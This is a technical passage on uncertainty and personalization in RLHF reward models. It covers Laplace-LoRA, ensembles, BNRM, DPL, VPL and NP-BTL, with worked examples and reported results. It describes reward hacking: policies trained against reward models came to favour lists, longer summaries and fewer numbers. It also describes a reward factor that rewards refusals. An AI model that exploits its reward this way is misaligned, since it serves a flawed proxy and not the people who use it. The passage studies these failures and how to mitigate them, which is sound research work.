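The random walk that sampled Bayesian REX's 64 weights is impractical for a whole language reward model. With 7 billion weights and 40,000 training comparisons, each step would have to score all 80,000 answers again, so 200,000 steps would take 16 billion scorings, whereas ordinary training goes through the data once or twice. Each posterior sample would be a complete copy of the network, about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. The walk would still explore very little, because a random change to billions of weights nearly always worsens the fit unless it is tiny.

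Assuming a Gaussian posterior removes the need for a walk, but a Gaussian over N weights has a covariance matrix with N² entries. Even for a small model with 70 million weights, that is 4.9 × 10¹⁵ entries. Researchers therefore either train a few complete models or treat only a small part of one model as uncertain.

### Ensembles, added matrices and last layers

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starts. Members that fit the data equally well can score unfamiliar answers differently, and developers use the spread of these scores as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The set isn't strictly a sample from the posterior, because each member is a best fit. Training and running five members takes about five times as much compute as one.

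Because the Bradley-Terry model leaves a constant undetermined for each prompt, one ensemble member's scores for a prompt might all be ten points above the others' scores. That member would then never supply the minimum, whatever it had learned. To prevent this, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a small multiple of (r(winner) + r(loser))² to the loss for each pair, which pushes the two rewards to sum to about zero.

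With low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a posterior can cover far fewer weights, which reduces computation. LoRA keeps each pretrained weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns a correction BA, the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one, so the layer uses W₀ + BA. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while a correction of rank 8 has 65,536. A posterior over the corrections still lets the features of every adapted layer vary.

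A posterior over only the last layer takes the least compute. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies a Laplace approximation to a final layer of about 512 weights on top of a frozen language model, mainly to decide which comparisons to ask people for. The covariance matrix has only 262,144 entries, but as in Bayesian REX, the posterior treats the features as known. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles of LoRA corrections did about as well as ensembles of full models in best-of-n sampling, while ensembles of last layers brought little improvement.

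### Laplace-LoRA, step by step

Yang and colleagues built their Bayesian reward model with Laplace-LoRA, which estimates a posterior over a model's LoRA weights after ordinary training. Let θ be the LoRA weights and D the labelled comparisons. The prior for each weight is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/λ.

The first step is to fit the model by maximizing

log P(D | θ) + log P(θ).

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry log-likelihood, and the second penalizes large weights. Call the result θ̂.

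The second step measures how sharply the log-likelihood falls as the weights move away from θ̂. The matrix H, which contains the negative second derivatives of the log-likelihood, describes this curvature. If the curvature is large in some direction, moving the weights that way would make the model fit the comparisons much worse. In directions where the curvature is near zero, the data hardly constrain the weights.

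Inverting the total curvature, including the prior's contribution, gives the covariance:

Σ = (H + λI)⁻¹.

The approximate posterior is a Gaussian with mean θ̂ and covariance Σ. With no data, H is zero and every weight keeps its prior variance of 1/λ.

A developer needs uncertainty about rewards rather than weights, so the fourth step replaces the network with a straight-line approximation near the fit:

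r_θ(x, y) ≈ r_θ̂(x, y) + gᵀ(θ − θ̂).

Here g is the gradient of the reward for that prompt and answer, which measures how much the reward would change if each weight moved slightly. A linear function of a Gaussian is also Gaussian, so the last step gives the reward a mean of r_θ̂(x, y) and a variance of

Λ(x, y) = gᵀΣg.

Suppose a model has two weights, λ = 1, and 20 training comparisons. In each comparison, both answers have the same amount of the second feature, but one has one more unit of the first. That answer wins 15 times. The fitted weights are 0.88 and 0. The curvature is 4.15 for the first weight and zero for the second, so their variances are 1/(4.15 + 1) = 0.19 and 1/(0 + 1) = 1. An answer with features (1,0) and another with features (1,2) both have a fitted reward of 0.88, but their variances are 0.19 and 0.19 + 4 × 1 = 4.19, because the second answer's reward also depends on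 a feature that never differed within a training comparison.

The approximation describes only weights close to one fit. If a very different set of weights explains the comparisons equally well, Σ does not include it, though an ensemble might. Λ is large for an unfamiliar answer only if the answer's gradient points in a poorly constrained direction.

### Turning variance into caution

Yang and colleagues considered two ways to penalize uncertainty, each with a constant k that the developer chooses:

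reward − k√Λ, or reward − kΛ.

Suppose answer A has a reward of 2.0 with variance 0.5, and answer B has a reward of 1.7 with variance 0.1. With k = 1, either penalty changes the choice from A to B.

| Answer | Fitted reward | Variance | After subtracting the standard deviation | After subtracting the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.29 | 1.5 |
| B | 1.7 | 0.1 | 1.38 | 1.6 |

Under the variance penalty, B scores higher than A only when k exceeds 0.75. Doubling every reward doubles the standard deviations and quadruples the variances, so a k that suits one reward model may be wrong for another whose rewards are on a different scale.

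Both formulas use the variance of a single answer's reward, which includes the constant that comparisons cannot determine. Suppose an independent constant, shared by every answer to the prompt, adds 1 to both variances. The variance penalty then gives 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B, so B still wins. The standard-deviation penalty gives 0.78 for A and 0.65 for B, so A wins again, although nothing relevant to the choice has changed. The variance penalty is safer in this respect.

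If the two rewards are independent, A is still the better answer with a probability of about 65 percent. Applying the penalty therefore means choosing the answer that is probably worse to reduce the risk of a bad one. Hahami and colleagues show that one standard Bayesian derivation instead adds a bonus for uncertainty. It assumes that an answer's probability of being optimal is proportional to exp(r/β), where β is the coefficient of the KL penalty, and averages this over the uncertain reward. Because the exponential curves upward, possible gains raise the average more than equal losses lower it. For a Gaussian reward, this amounts to adding Λ/(2β) to the mean. With β = 1, A's reward rises to 2.25 and B's to 1.75, so the gap between them grows.

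Bayes' rule thus does not require caution, but a developer may choose it if they do not trust the model's average where optimization finds high scores.

### The best-of-n experiment

In 2024 Yang and colleagues tested Laplace-LoRA in an artificial setting like the one Gao and colleagues introduced. The policy was a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxy reward model had 70 million. The gold model, which stood in for human judgement, was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences.

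The experiment used 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The same answers were enough for every value of n, because once a prompt's answers are sorted by proxy score, one can calculate how often each would rank first in a random group of n. The average gold score, weighted by those frequencies, is the expected gold score of best-of-n sampling. At n = 12,500, the usual formula gives a KL divergence of about 8.4.

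With the ordinary reward model, the gold score began to fall at large n while the proxy score kept rising. Subtracting the Laplace-LoRA penalty reduced this problem, and the penalty grew with n, as expected if the search was reaching less familiar answers. The two penalties performed similarly, though the variance penalty may have been slightly better at small KL divergences. An ensemble without any penalty also clearly beat the single model, and an ensemble with Laplace-LoRA applied to every member did better still. Yang and colleagues published these results only as curves, so it is hard to say how large the gains were.

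The combined method averages the members' rewards and gives the average a variance of (1/n²) times the sum of the members' variances, where n is now the number of members. If five members each have a variance of 0.5, the average has a variance of 0.1. This formula assumes that the members' errors are independent. If all five made the same error, the variance of the average would still be 0.5. The formula also has no term for disagreement between the members' fitted rewards, so the calculated variance can be low even when those rewards differ widely.

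As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the "human" judge was a model. The policy and proxy were tiny by current standards. The paper's conclusion also claims a gain in reinforcement learning, but its results section covers only best-of-n sampling, which selects among answers without changing the policy's weights.

### When every member makes the same mistake

Averaging the rewards from an ensemble works well against errors that differ between its members. In a toy environment from *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), single reward networks gave rewards that were too high to situations outside their training data, and some agents trained from scratch on those rewards failed. An ensemble of five networks eliminated the failures because its members rarely overrated the same situations.

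Language reward models have more in common, usually including the pretrained network they start from. To examine how much this matters, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained T5, a language model, five times at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed, which also affected the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. They built "pretrain ensembles" from models with different pretraining runs and "finetune ensembles" from models that shared one.

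Accuracy on familiar test data barely varied among the 25 models. At the largest size, it was 71.4 percent for summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But accuracy did not show how often the models disagreed in best-of-16 sampling. In both summarization and dialogue, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different answers more than half the time.

The disagreement made ensembles useful. In best-of-n sampling on the Reddit task, a larger reward model scored the selected summary above one from the original policy in 85.3 percent of cases for the average single model, 87.3 percent for a finetune ensemble and 90 percent for a pretrain ensemble. The larger model had been trained on the same comparisons as the models it assessed, but single models also did worse when evaluated by a language model that had not seen those comparisons.

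Reinforcement learning was a harder test because it moved the policy much further. The judge's score often fell while the training objective rose. This happened most often with single models, in many cases with finetune ensembles, and only at the smallest size with pretrain ensembles. Scores from the judge that had not seen the comparisons showed more over-optimization than scores from the one that had.

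Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes that every member rewarded. In the dialogue task, about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data contained lists. After reinforcement learning against the pretrain ensemble, about 50 percent of the model's answers did. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. In a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error. Penalizing disagreement could not have prevented these changes, because the members agreed.

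Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the problem as a formula. If J members each have an error variance of σ² and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the ensemble's average error is

σ² (1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J).

If the errors of the ensemble members are uncorrelated, averaging five members reduces the variance from σ² to 0.2σ². If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five reduces it only to 0.6σ², and adding more members cannot bring it below 0.5σ². In one of the paper's tests, four real reward models reduced the error about as much as 1.5 independent ones would have.

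The remaining error matters more as the number of candidate answers grows. Afrin and Shihab give an upper bound on how much the average overrates the selected answer, assuming the errors have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Part of this bound grows in proportion to √(log K), where K is the number of candidates. Going from 32 candidates to 12,500 would raise that part by about 65 percent.

They also prove that an error shared by all the members cannot be detected from the members' scores alone. Suppose five reward models all give an answer a score of 3. Its true quality might be 3, or it might be 1 with every model overrating it by 2. The scores and the disagreement are the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

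It is less clear that penalizing disagreement improves on a plain average. Eisenstein and colleagues found small differences between ways of combining scores, with the average usually at or near the top. Afrin and Shihab compared several on GSM8K, a set of school math problems whose answers a program can check. For each of 120 test problems, they used five reward models to choose from 32 attempts by a small language model. The plain average picked a correct attempt for 12 problems, the average with an uncertainty penalty for 13, and the best single model for 9. A perfect selector would have done so for 44. Averaging five models was slightly better than using one of them, even allowing for chance, but the test was too small for a difference of one problem to show whether the penalty helps.

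*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model against the combined judgements of several evaluator models. The reward curve was smoother than with one evaluator, and accuracy rose at first. Late in training, the ensemble's reward kept increasing while accuracy on GSM8K fell. The model had learned patterns of reasoning that most evaluators endorsed even though the solutions were wrong.

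Ensembles might work better if their members were more diverse. Separate pretraining helped in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, but it takes a lot of compute and did not stop lists from becoming more common. Yang and colleagues mention a proposal that needs less compute, which trains LoRA members with an extra term to keep them from becoming too similar. More diversity lowers ρ, but it cannot correct a preference for length that is present in the comparisons.

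Another reply is to use an uncertainty measure that grows with distance from the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend exploring such methods because ensembles tend to understate uncertainty far from that data. Laplace-LoRA is a candidate, since Λ is large when an answer relies on weights that the comparisons did not constrain. But its gradients come from the same pretrained network as its rewards, so it may not detect that an answer is unusual. Yang and colleagues tested it on average gold scores and didn't check whether it would penalize lists or padding.

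The surest remedy is to compare some of the scores with something outside the ensemble, such as a program that checks mathematical answers. Afrin and Shihab derive a guarantee from two outside measures whose errors are unrelated. Their sample of 80 GSM8K problems was far too small for the guarantee to be informative, and they estimate that they would need about 100,000 pairs of answers. For open-ended writing, it is hard to find even one measure that doesn't share the reward models' biases.

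### A prior against superficial cues

The errors that remained after ensembling mostly involved length and format. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) tried to discourage a reward model from relying on such cues. Their method, BNRM, puts distributions on the last layer's weights and on the features that feed into that layer.

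An ordinary last layer multiplies thousands of features by positive or negative weights. BNRM uses 1,024 factors instead, with a reward of

r(x, y) = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K.

Here θ measures how strongly each factor is present in one answer, and Φ holds factor weights that are the same for all answers. All of these numbers are nonnegative and have Gamma priors. The published algorithm uses Gamma(1,1), whose density e^(−t) is highest at zero. Under this prior, most factors are weak in any given answer, and many have little influence on the reward.

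If three factors have strengths of 0.9, 0 and 2.0 and weights of 1.5, 0.8 and 0.01, the reward is 1.35 + 0 + 0.02 = 1.37. If the third factor measured length, even a very long answer would gain almost nothing from its length. The hope is that training will drive the weights of misleading cues towards zero. But the prior doesn't identify length as misleading, so the model has to learn from the comparisons that length predicts preferences less reliably than other factors do.

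The exact posterior has no usable formula, so BNRM approximates it with amortized variational inference. A language model reads the prompt and answer, and small added networks output a shape k and a scale s for each factor. These define a Weibull distribution, which covers only positive numbers. To draw a value, the algorithm picks a random u between 0 and 1 and computes s(−log(1 − u))^(1/k). With s = 1, k = 2 and u = 0.5, the result is 0.83. The randomness enters only through u, so gradient descent can adjust k and s. The weights Φ have their own Weibull distributions.

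Training maximizes the expected Bradley-Terry log-likelihood minus η times the KL divergences from the two sets of distributions to their priors. Ordinary variational inference would weight an answer's KL term and log-likelihood equally. Duan and colleagues set η to 0.00001, which worked best in their tests. The prior on each answer's factors therefore has very little effect on their distributions, and the width of those distributions is not a posterior uncertainty in the strict sense.

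With a 2-billion-parameter model and 40,000 training comparisons, BNRM was more accurate than both an ordinary reward model and an average of three such models, on held-out data from the training source and on three other benchmarks.

| Accuracy on (percent) | Ordinary model | Ensemble of three | BNRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback (training source) | 68.8 | 69.9 | 74.2 |
| HHH-Alignment | 70.3 | 72.2 | 83.6 |
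| MT-Bench | 69.1 | 71.1 | 75.2 |
| RewardBench | 64.5 | 65.2 | 72.5 |

BNRM added 1.3 percent to the training time of an 8-billion-parameter model, far less than an ensemble would. In these runs, BNRM's learning rate was five times that of the baselines, so some of its advantage over them may come from the learning rate rather than the prior.

BNRM's resistance to length bias is easier to see on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer is deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and reward was 0.49 for the ordinary model and 0.12 for BNRM. Accuracy rose only from 33.6 to 36.3 percent, still below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so BNRM evidently still rewards other features of the polished wrong answers.

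Duan and colleagues also ran best-of-n sampling with up to 405 answers for each of 1,000 prompts. The ordinary model showed over-optimization as n grew, while the answers BNRM chose continued to score well under the gold model. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on the same collection of preference data as the proxies, so it might share some of their biases.

The BNRM paper also used reinforcement learning to train two language models with 8 billion parameters against a BNRM reward model, and measured their accuracy on eight benchmarks. It reports average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points over the untrained starting models, but the starting averages in its table don't match the individual scores. Recalculating the averages from those scores gives gains of about 7.5 and 0.2 points. Nearly all of the first model's gain comes from two benchmarks. On one of them, a set of trivia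 questions, accuracy rose from 33 to 72 percent, which more likely reflects a change in how the model answers than new knowledge. For the second model, four of the five competing methods have higher averages than BNRM. The benchmarks measure general ability, so they test over-optimization only indirectly.

Researchers can inspect the factors, which is an advantage over an ordinary last layer. One of the more heavily weighted factors responded most strongly to an answer that refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. Its weight is positive, so it raised the reward for that refusal. Most of the examples it responded to strongly came from safety questions, where refusing is often correct, so the model may have learned that refusals are good without learning when they are appropriate.

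### The same caution for every user

A posterior over weights pools many people's choices, so a few comparisons from one user barely change it. Uncertainty penalties don't adapt to the user either, because they depend only on the prompt and the answer. In the example of the panicking speaker, a penalty large enough to rank the blunt reply first would rank it first for everyone, including the 70 percent who prefer the warm one.

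## How can a few comparisons reveal what one person wants?

A reward model trained on many people's pooled labels follows the majority, as with the warm and blunt replies to the panicking speaker. If 60 percent of a chatbot's users like long answers and 40 percent like short ones, the Bradley-Terry model fits a probability of 0.6 that the long answer wins. It therefore ranks long answers higher, which is wrong for every user who likes short ones. The 0.6 doesn't describe any of these users, though it would fit a single person with a slight preference for long answers.

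### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the labeller's identity or the instruction the labeller was following. In a well-known dataset from the AI company Anthropic, some labels record which answer is more helpful and others record which is more harmless. When a model is trained on the combined data, its input does not show which of these criteria each label used.

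Write u(a, z) for the value of answer a when the hidden context is z. A labeller picks a over b if u(a, z) is larger than u(b, z), so pooled labels reveal only how often that happens across all values of z. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to such labels ranks answers by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory:

Borda(a) = the average, over the available answers b, of P(a beats b).

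The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random and a model that can give each answer any reward.

A Borda count ignores how much people care. The paper gives the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. If 80 percent of users lose one unit of value from seeing the information and the other 20 percent gain 20 units, showing it adds 3.2 units per user on average. But showing it loses four comparisons in five, so the reward model ranks it below the alternative.

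The Borda count also depends on which other answers are in the data. Suppose 60 percent of users rank long answers first, medium second and short last, and 40 percent rank medium first, short second and long last. Most users prefer long to medium, but if we leave out comparisons of an answer with itself, the Borda counts are 0.6 for long, 0.7 for medium and 0.2 for short. Medium has the highest count because everyone prefers it to short, so the fitted model ranks it first. If the majority falsely claimed to prefer short to medium, the counts would become 0.6 for long, 0.4 for medium and 0.5 for short, and long would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive to misreport, which exists whenever many people's labels determine one reward.

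### Measuring disagreement among anonymous labellers

Distributional preference learning, or DPL, is their first step towards a remedy. It gives each answer a distribution of rewards in place of a single number. In one version, a network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, and the probability that A beats B is the chance that a random draw from A's Gaussian exceeds a draw from B's:

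P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

A wide distribution indicates that hidden context matters for that answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained DPL on the combined helpfulness and harmlessness data and used it against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer harmful requests. Many jailbreaks set helpfulness against harmlessness, so an answer that complies scores well on one and badly on the other, which makes its distribution wide. Penalizing width made the reward model much less likely to prefer such answers. The penalty resembles those for epistemic uncertainty, but this spread comes from conflicting standards, so more labels of the same kind would not shrink it.

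DPL still can't adapt to an individual, because it gives each answer the same distribution for every user. In the 60/40 example, it could give both long and short answers wide distributions. A user who has just chosen a short answer will probably choose another short one, but the model has no variable that links the two choices.

Even a better method could not recover individual preferences from anonymous labels. Suppose half the labels comparing length favour long answers, and half the labels comparing tone favour formal ones. The people who like long answers might also like formal ones, or they might like casual ones, and the totals would be the same either way. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, cite proofs that infinitely many mixtures of preferences can fit the same anonymous data. Their more modest goal is a small set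 of reward functions in which the share that scores A above B matches the share of people who prefer A. They prove that a set of size proportional to 1/ε can bring the average squared error down to ε.

A set of preference types can match a population's disagreements and still mislead about a person. If half of people prefer long, formal answers and the other half prefer short, casual ones, a set split evenly between "long and casual" and "short and formal" would still match the share of people who prefer each length and each tone. But after seeing someone choose a long answer, a system using that set would predict that they like casual prose, when they actually prefer formal prose. To learn which tastes go together, developers need to know which comparisons came from the same person.

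### Updating a belief about one person

Now suppose the developer knows that there are two types of user, one preferring short answers and the other long ones, and that users choose the answer their type prefers 90 percent of the time. A new user has a 0.4 chance of being the type that prefers short answers. If they choose the short answer, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that they are that type by 0.9/0.1 = 9.

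| Newcomer's choices | Belief in the short type | Predicted preference for short |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| short | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| short, short | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| short, long | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The odds that the person is the short type rise from 2:3 to 6:1 after one comparison and to 54:1 after two. Two comparisons are therefore enough to reverse the model's prediction, however many labels went into training. The predicted probability that the person picks the short answer can approach 0.9 but not exceed it, because even a person known to be the short type picks a long answer one time in ten.

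This calculation needs a list of types and a formula for how each type chooses. Nobody has such a list for real users, but a developer can try to learn both the list and the formula from many people's comparisons if the data are grouped by person.

### VPL: a hidden vector for each user

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, replace the list of types with a vector z, a short list of numbers that stands for one user's tastes. The reward depends on both the answer and the vector, and the Bradley-Terry rule becomes

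P(A preferred to B | z) = σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z)).

Nobody tells the model what the numbers in z mean. Training gives them whatever meaning helps to predict people's choices.

In the language version of VPL, a pretrained language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers. Another network, the encoder, processes the two answers in each steering comparison as a pair. A self-attention layer then combines the pairs, so the encoding of each comparison can depend on the others. The encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution over z, written q(z | C), where C is the set of steering comparisons. To score a new answer, VPL draws a z from this distribution, attaches it to the answer's numbers and feeds both to a small network that returns the reward. Like BNRM, VPL uses amortized variational inference, but its approximate posterior describes a user rather than an answer.

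The encoder and the reward network train together. Fitting the model by maximum likelihood would mean averaging over every possible z for every label, which is intractable, so VPL maximizes a lower bound. For a label y on a new pair from the same person,

log P(y) ≥ E[log P(y | z)] − KL(q(z | C) ‖ p(z)),

where the expectation is over z drawn from q and p(z) is the prior. The first term rewards the encoder for distributions that predict the person's other choices. The second charges it for moving away from the prior.

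The KL penalty can lead the model to ignore the person altogether. In the two-type example, a pooled model predicts each label with an average log-likelihood of −0.68. Exact beliefs based on two earlier answers raise the first term to −0.51, but the average KL penalty is 0.50, so the bound is −1.01, which is worse than the pooled model's score. No encoder can beat the pooled model on a single label, because the left side of the inequality is the pooled log-likelihood. The hidden vector becomes worthwhile when one penalty covers several of the person's labels (three are just enough here) or when the developer gives the penalty a small weight. When the model ignores the person, which statisticians call posterior collapse, the encoder returns the prior for everybody and VPL becomes an ordinary reward model.

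For larger datasets, Poddar and colleagues found they also needed to repeat each training label four or eight times, each time with a different sample of the same person's other comparisons. This teaches the encoder that different sets of comparisons can reflect the same tastes.

### Putting different users on one scale

Comparisons only loosely determine the scale of a person's rewards. In VPL, different values of z produced rewards of very different sizes, which is a problem when one policy is trained to serve all users. If one user's rewards run from −2 to 2 and another's from −20 to 20, the policy will mostly learn to serve the second.

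The fix is to replace an answer's reward for a given z with the average probability that the answer beats others from the dataset. Suppose three answers have rewards of 2, 0 and −2 for one user and 20, 0 and −20 for another. When each answer is compared with the other two, the new rewards are 0.93, 0.50 and 0.07 for the first user and almost exactly 1, 0.5 and 0 for the second, so the tenfold difference in scale nearly disappears.

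This average is a Borda count again. It does less harm here because it summarizes the preferences of one kind of user instead of adding up the votes of people who disagree. But it compresses differences among the best answers. Improving an answer that already wins 99 percent of its comparisons can raise its average by at most 0.01, even if the user would care a great deal about the improvement.

### What VPL achieved with simulated users

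The robot experiments used simulation, with programmed preferences in place of people. In one task, an agent had to navigate a maze to the goal a user preferred. In others, a robot arm placed a box in one of two positions, and a household robot put a bowl in one of five locations. A policy trained on the pooled reward went to a wrong goal in the maze and placed the box at random. VPL inferred the preferred goal from a few comparisons and did about as well in the maze as a policy given the user's true goal. Rescaling the rewards improved VPL's results. VPL can also use its posterior to choose which questions to ask.

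For language, Poddar and colleagues built simulated users from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that rates answers for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well they follow instructions. Each simulated user judges answers by one of these ratings. A second dataset, Pets, has two users who agree on the best and worst of four animals but disagree about the middle two. Most of the tests used GPT-2, a small, old language model. The table gives the percentage of choices that each reward model predicted correctly.

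| Data | Pooled Bradley-Terry | DPL | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairs | 94.9 | 95.0 | 100 |
| Pets, only pairs in dispute | 63.3 | 70.6 | 100 |
| UltraFeedback, two users | 49.8 | 49.6 | 74.8 |
| UltraFeedback, four users | 53.5 | 52.9 | 61.5 |
| UltraFeedback, two users (Llama 2, 7 billion parameters) | 47.2 | 49.5 | 76.4 |

The 49.8 percent comes from the design of the dataset. Poddar and colleagues removed every pair on which all the users agreed or were undecided. With two users who always disagree, any model that ignores the user is right about one and wrong about the other, so it scores about 50 percent if they are equally common. VPL's result still shows that it avoided posterior collapse, because a collapsed encoder would also have scored about 50 percent. The gain was much smaller with four users, and it is unclear how much of the difficulty lay in identifying the users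 and how much in predicting their ratings from text.

People also make mistakes, so VPL was tested with some of the labels in the steering comparisons flipped at test time. It still beat the pooled model and DPL with a quarter of the labels flipped, and longer lists of comparisons helped. With half of them flipped, its accuracy matched the pooled model's.

Poddar and colleagues take this last result as a sign that VPL does no worse than an ordinary model when the comparisons are uninformative, but on data where two users always disagree, an encoder that confidently assigned people to the wrong type half the time would also score 50 percent. Accuracy alone can't distinguish that encoder from one that is correctly uncertain about each person's type. Overconfidence is a practical concern because the encoder was trained on clean labels. In the two-type example, flipping a quarter of the answers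 lowers their reliability from 90 to 70 percent, so the belief after two short answers should be 0.78. Updating as if the answers were still 90 percent reliable would give 0.98. Better evidence that VPL does no worse comes from a separate test on data without conflicting users, where it matched the ordinary model.

### NP-BTL: averaging what the comparisons have in common

Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, use a neural process, a type of network trained to predict new observations from a small set of earlier ones. Their reward model, NP-BTL, turns each steering comparison into a vector with one network, averages the vectors and passes the average through a second network:

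z = h₂( (1/N) Σ h₁(winner_j, loser_j) ).

A third network computes the reward from the answer and z. The order of the comparisons makes no difference, and the same model accepts any number of them. In each training step, the algorithm picks a user, puts some of that user's comparisons in the context, and adjusts all the networks to predict other comparisons by the same user. The number in the context varies from zero to ten, so the model also learns to make predictions for a user when it has none of their comparisons.

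The first test used artificial options, each a number between 0 and 1, and two equally common types of user. Both types rank options up to 0.5 in the same way. Above 0.5, one type prefers higher numbers and the other prefers lower ones. The types disagree on half of all random pairs, so the best possible accuracy without any information about the user is 75 percent. These simulated users never make mistakes, so a single comparison on which the types disagree identifies the user. After N random comparisons, exact Bayesian updating would reach an accuracy of 1 − 0.25 × (1/2)^N.

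| Steering comparisons | NP-BTL accuracy (percent) | Exact updating (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.2 | 75.0 |
| 1 | 80.0 | 87.5 |
| 3 | 88.2 | 96.9 |
| 5 | 93.6 | 99.2 |
| 10 | 97.2 | over 99.9 |

NP-BTL learns a lot from ten comparisons, but exact updating would do nearly as well with three. Averaging the comparisons may partly explain the gap. Under Bayes' rule, one revealing comparison is enough to determine what the person wants, however many uninformative ones surround it, but in an average of ten it contributes only a tenth. The average also discards the number of comparisons, so giving the same answer to the same question twice produces the same z as giving it once, even though the second answer raised the belief from 0.86 to 0.98 in the earlier example.

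The published version computes a single vector rather than a distribution over vectors. Kobalczyk and colleagues note that neural processes allow either and say they chose the vector for simplicity. The model's predictions can still be suitably cautious, because training on many other people teaches it to predict something near 0.5 when the types disagree and the context is uninformative. But as with an ordinary reward model, a prediction of 0.5 could mean either that there is too little information about the person's preference or that the person is known to like both options equally, so it doesn't show whether another question would help.

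Kobalczyk and colleagues also used UltraFeedback, with one simulated user who always chose the more helpful answer and another who always chose the more honest one. On pairs where the two disagreed, the pooled model averaged 50 percent accuracy. With ten comparisons, NP-BTL came close to the accuracy of separate reward models trained for each user.

Real pairs are seldom so revealing, since a helpful answer is usually honest too. The paper works out what this costs. Suppose the helpfulness and honesty scores are normally distributed with correlation ρ, and someone sees one choice by a user who follows one of the two scores. The best possible guess about which score it is has an error rate of

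1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π).

At ρ = −1, the scores always conflict, so the error is zero. The error rises to 25 percent with no correlation and 37 percent at ρ = 0.7. At ρ = 0.7, the users would disagree on only about a quarter of pairs, and for the other three quarters the guess is no better than chance.

Training also suffers when users agree on too many comparisons. On the UltraFeedback data, a model was noticeably less accurate when users disagreed on half of its training pairs than when they disagreed on 75 or 100 percent, with the same test used in each case. If most comparisons have the same answer for every user, training teaches the network little about how users differ.

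### Shared features and personal weights

A simpler design gives the reward model a set of features that everyone shares and gives each user only a list of weights:

r_i(x, y) = λ_i · φ(x, y).

Here φ(x, y) is the list of features for an answer, and λ_i is the list of weights for user i. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) calls this the standard structure in work on personalization and traces it to *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings et al., 2025) and *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong et al., 2025). *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin et al., 2025) also builds on shared reward features.

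Once the features are fixed, inferring λ is the same problem as inferring the weights of a driving robot's reward, and a random walk or a Laplace approximation can estimate the posterior. But here a network learns the features from many people's comparisons, so nobody has to specify them by hand.

Data from the training users can also supply a better prior. Suppose the features are length and warmth, and each weight varies between people with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. People who like long answers also tend to like warm ones, with a correlation of 0.6 between the weights. A newcomer compares two equally warm answers that differ by one unit of length, and picks the longer one. The most probable weights are then 0.40 for length and 0.24 for warmth. The estimate for warmth rises because of the correlation, even though the answers did not differ in warmth. A uniform prior like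 the one used for the driving robot would not have allowed this inference.

*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) describes each user as a mixture of a few prototypes. In one version, each prototype is an ideal point in a space of answers, and users prefer answers closer to their own ideal point. If the prototypes' ideal lengths are 100 and 500 words, a user with weights of 0.25 and 0.75 prefers 400 words. This version can represent a preference for a middling amount of a feature, which a weighted sum of raw features can't. For a new user, *PAL* keeps the prototypes and the mapping of answers into the space fixed and fits only the user's weights, so it has few numbers to learn. It gives a single best estimate of the weights, without a posterior. Before a new user has compared any answers, the average of the training users' weights can serve as a default.

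Another option is to train a network with several final layers, or heads, and treat each as a candidate for the user's reward. Bayes' rule multiplies each head's weight by the probability the head gave to each of the user's choices. Suppose three heads start with equal weights and give each of the user's choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. After three comparisons, their normalized weights are 0.77, 0.19 and 0.04. Reweighting takes almost no computation, since the network itself doesn't change. But it only works if the heads differ in the ways users do. Heads trained on the same pooled labels will all fit the same 0.6 preference for long answers, however different their random starts, and no reweighting can make them model a user who wants short ones.

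Similarly, to learn separate shared features, a model needs training data from people who weigh those features differently. If everyone in the data cares twice as much about warmth as about length, their choices depend only on 2 × warmth + length, and a model can predict all of them without separating the two features. Such a model can't represent the preferences of a newcomer who wants warm but short answers, and recruiting more people with the same 2:1 ratio wouldn't help.

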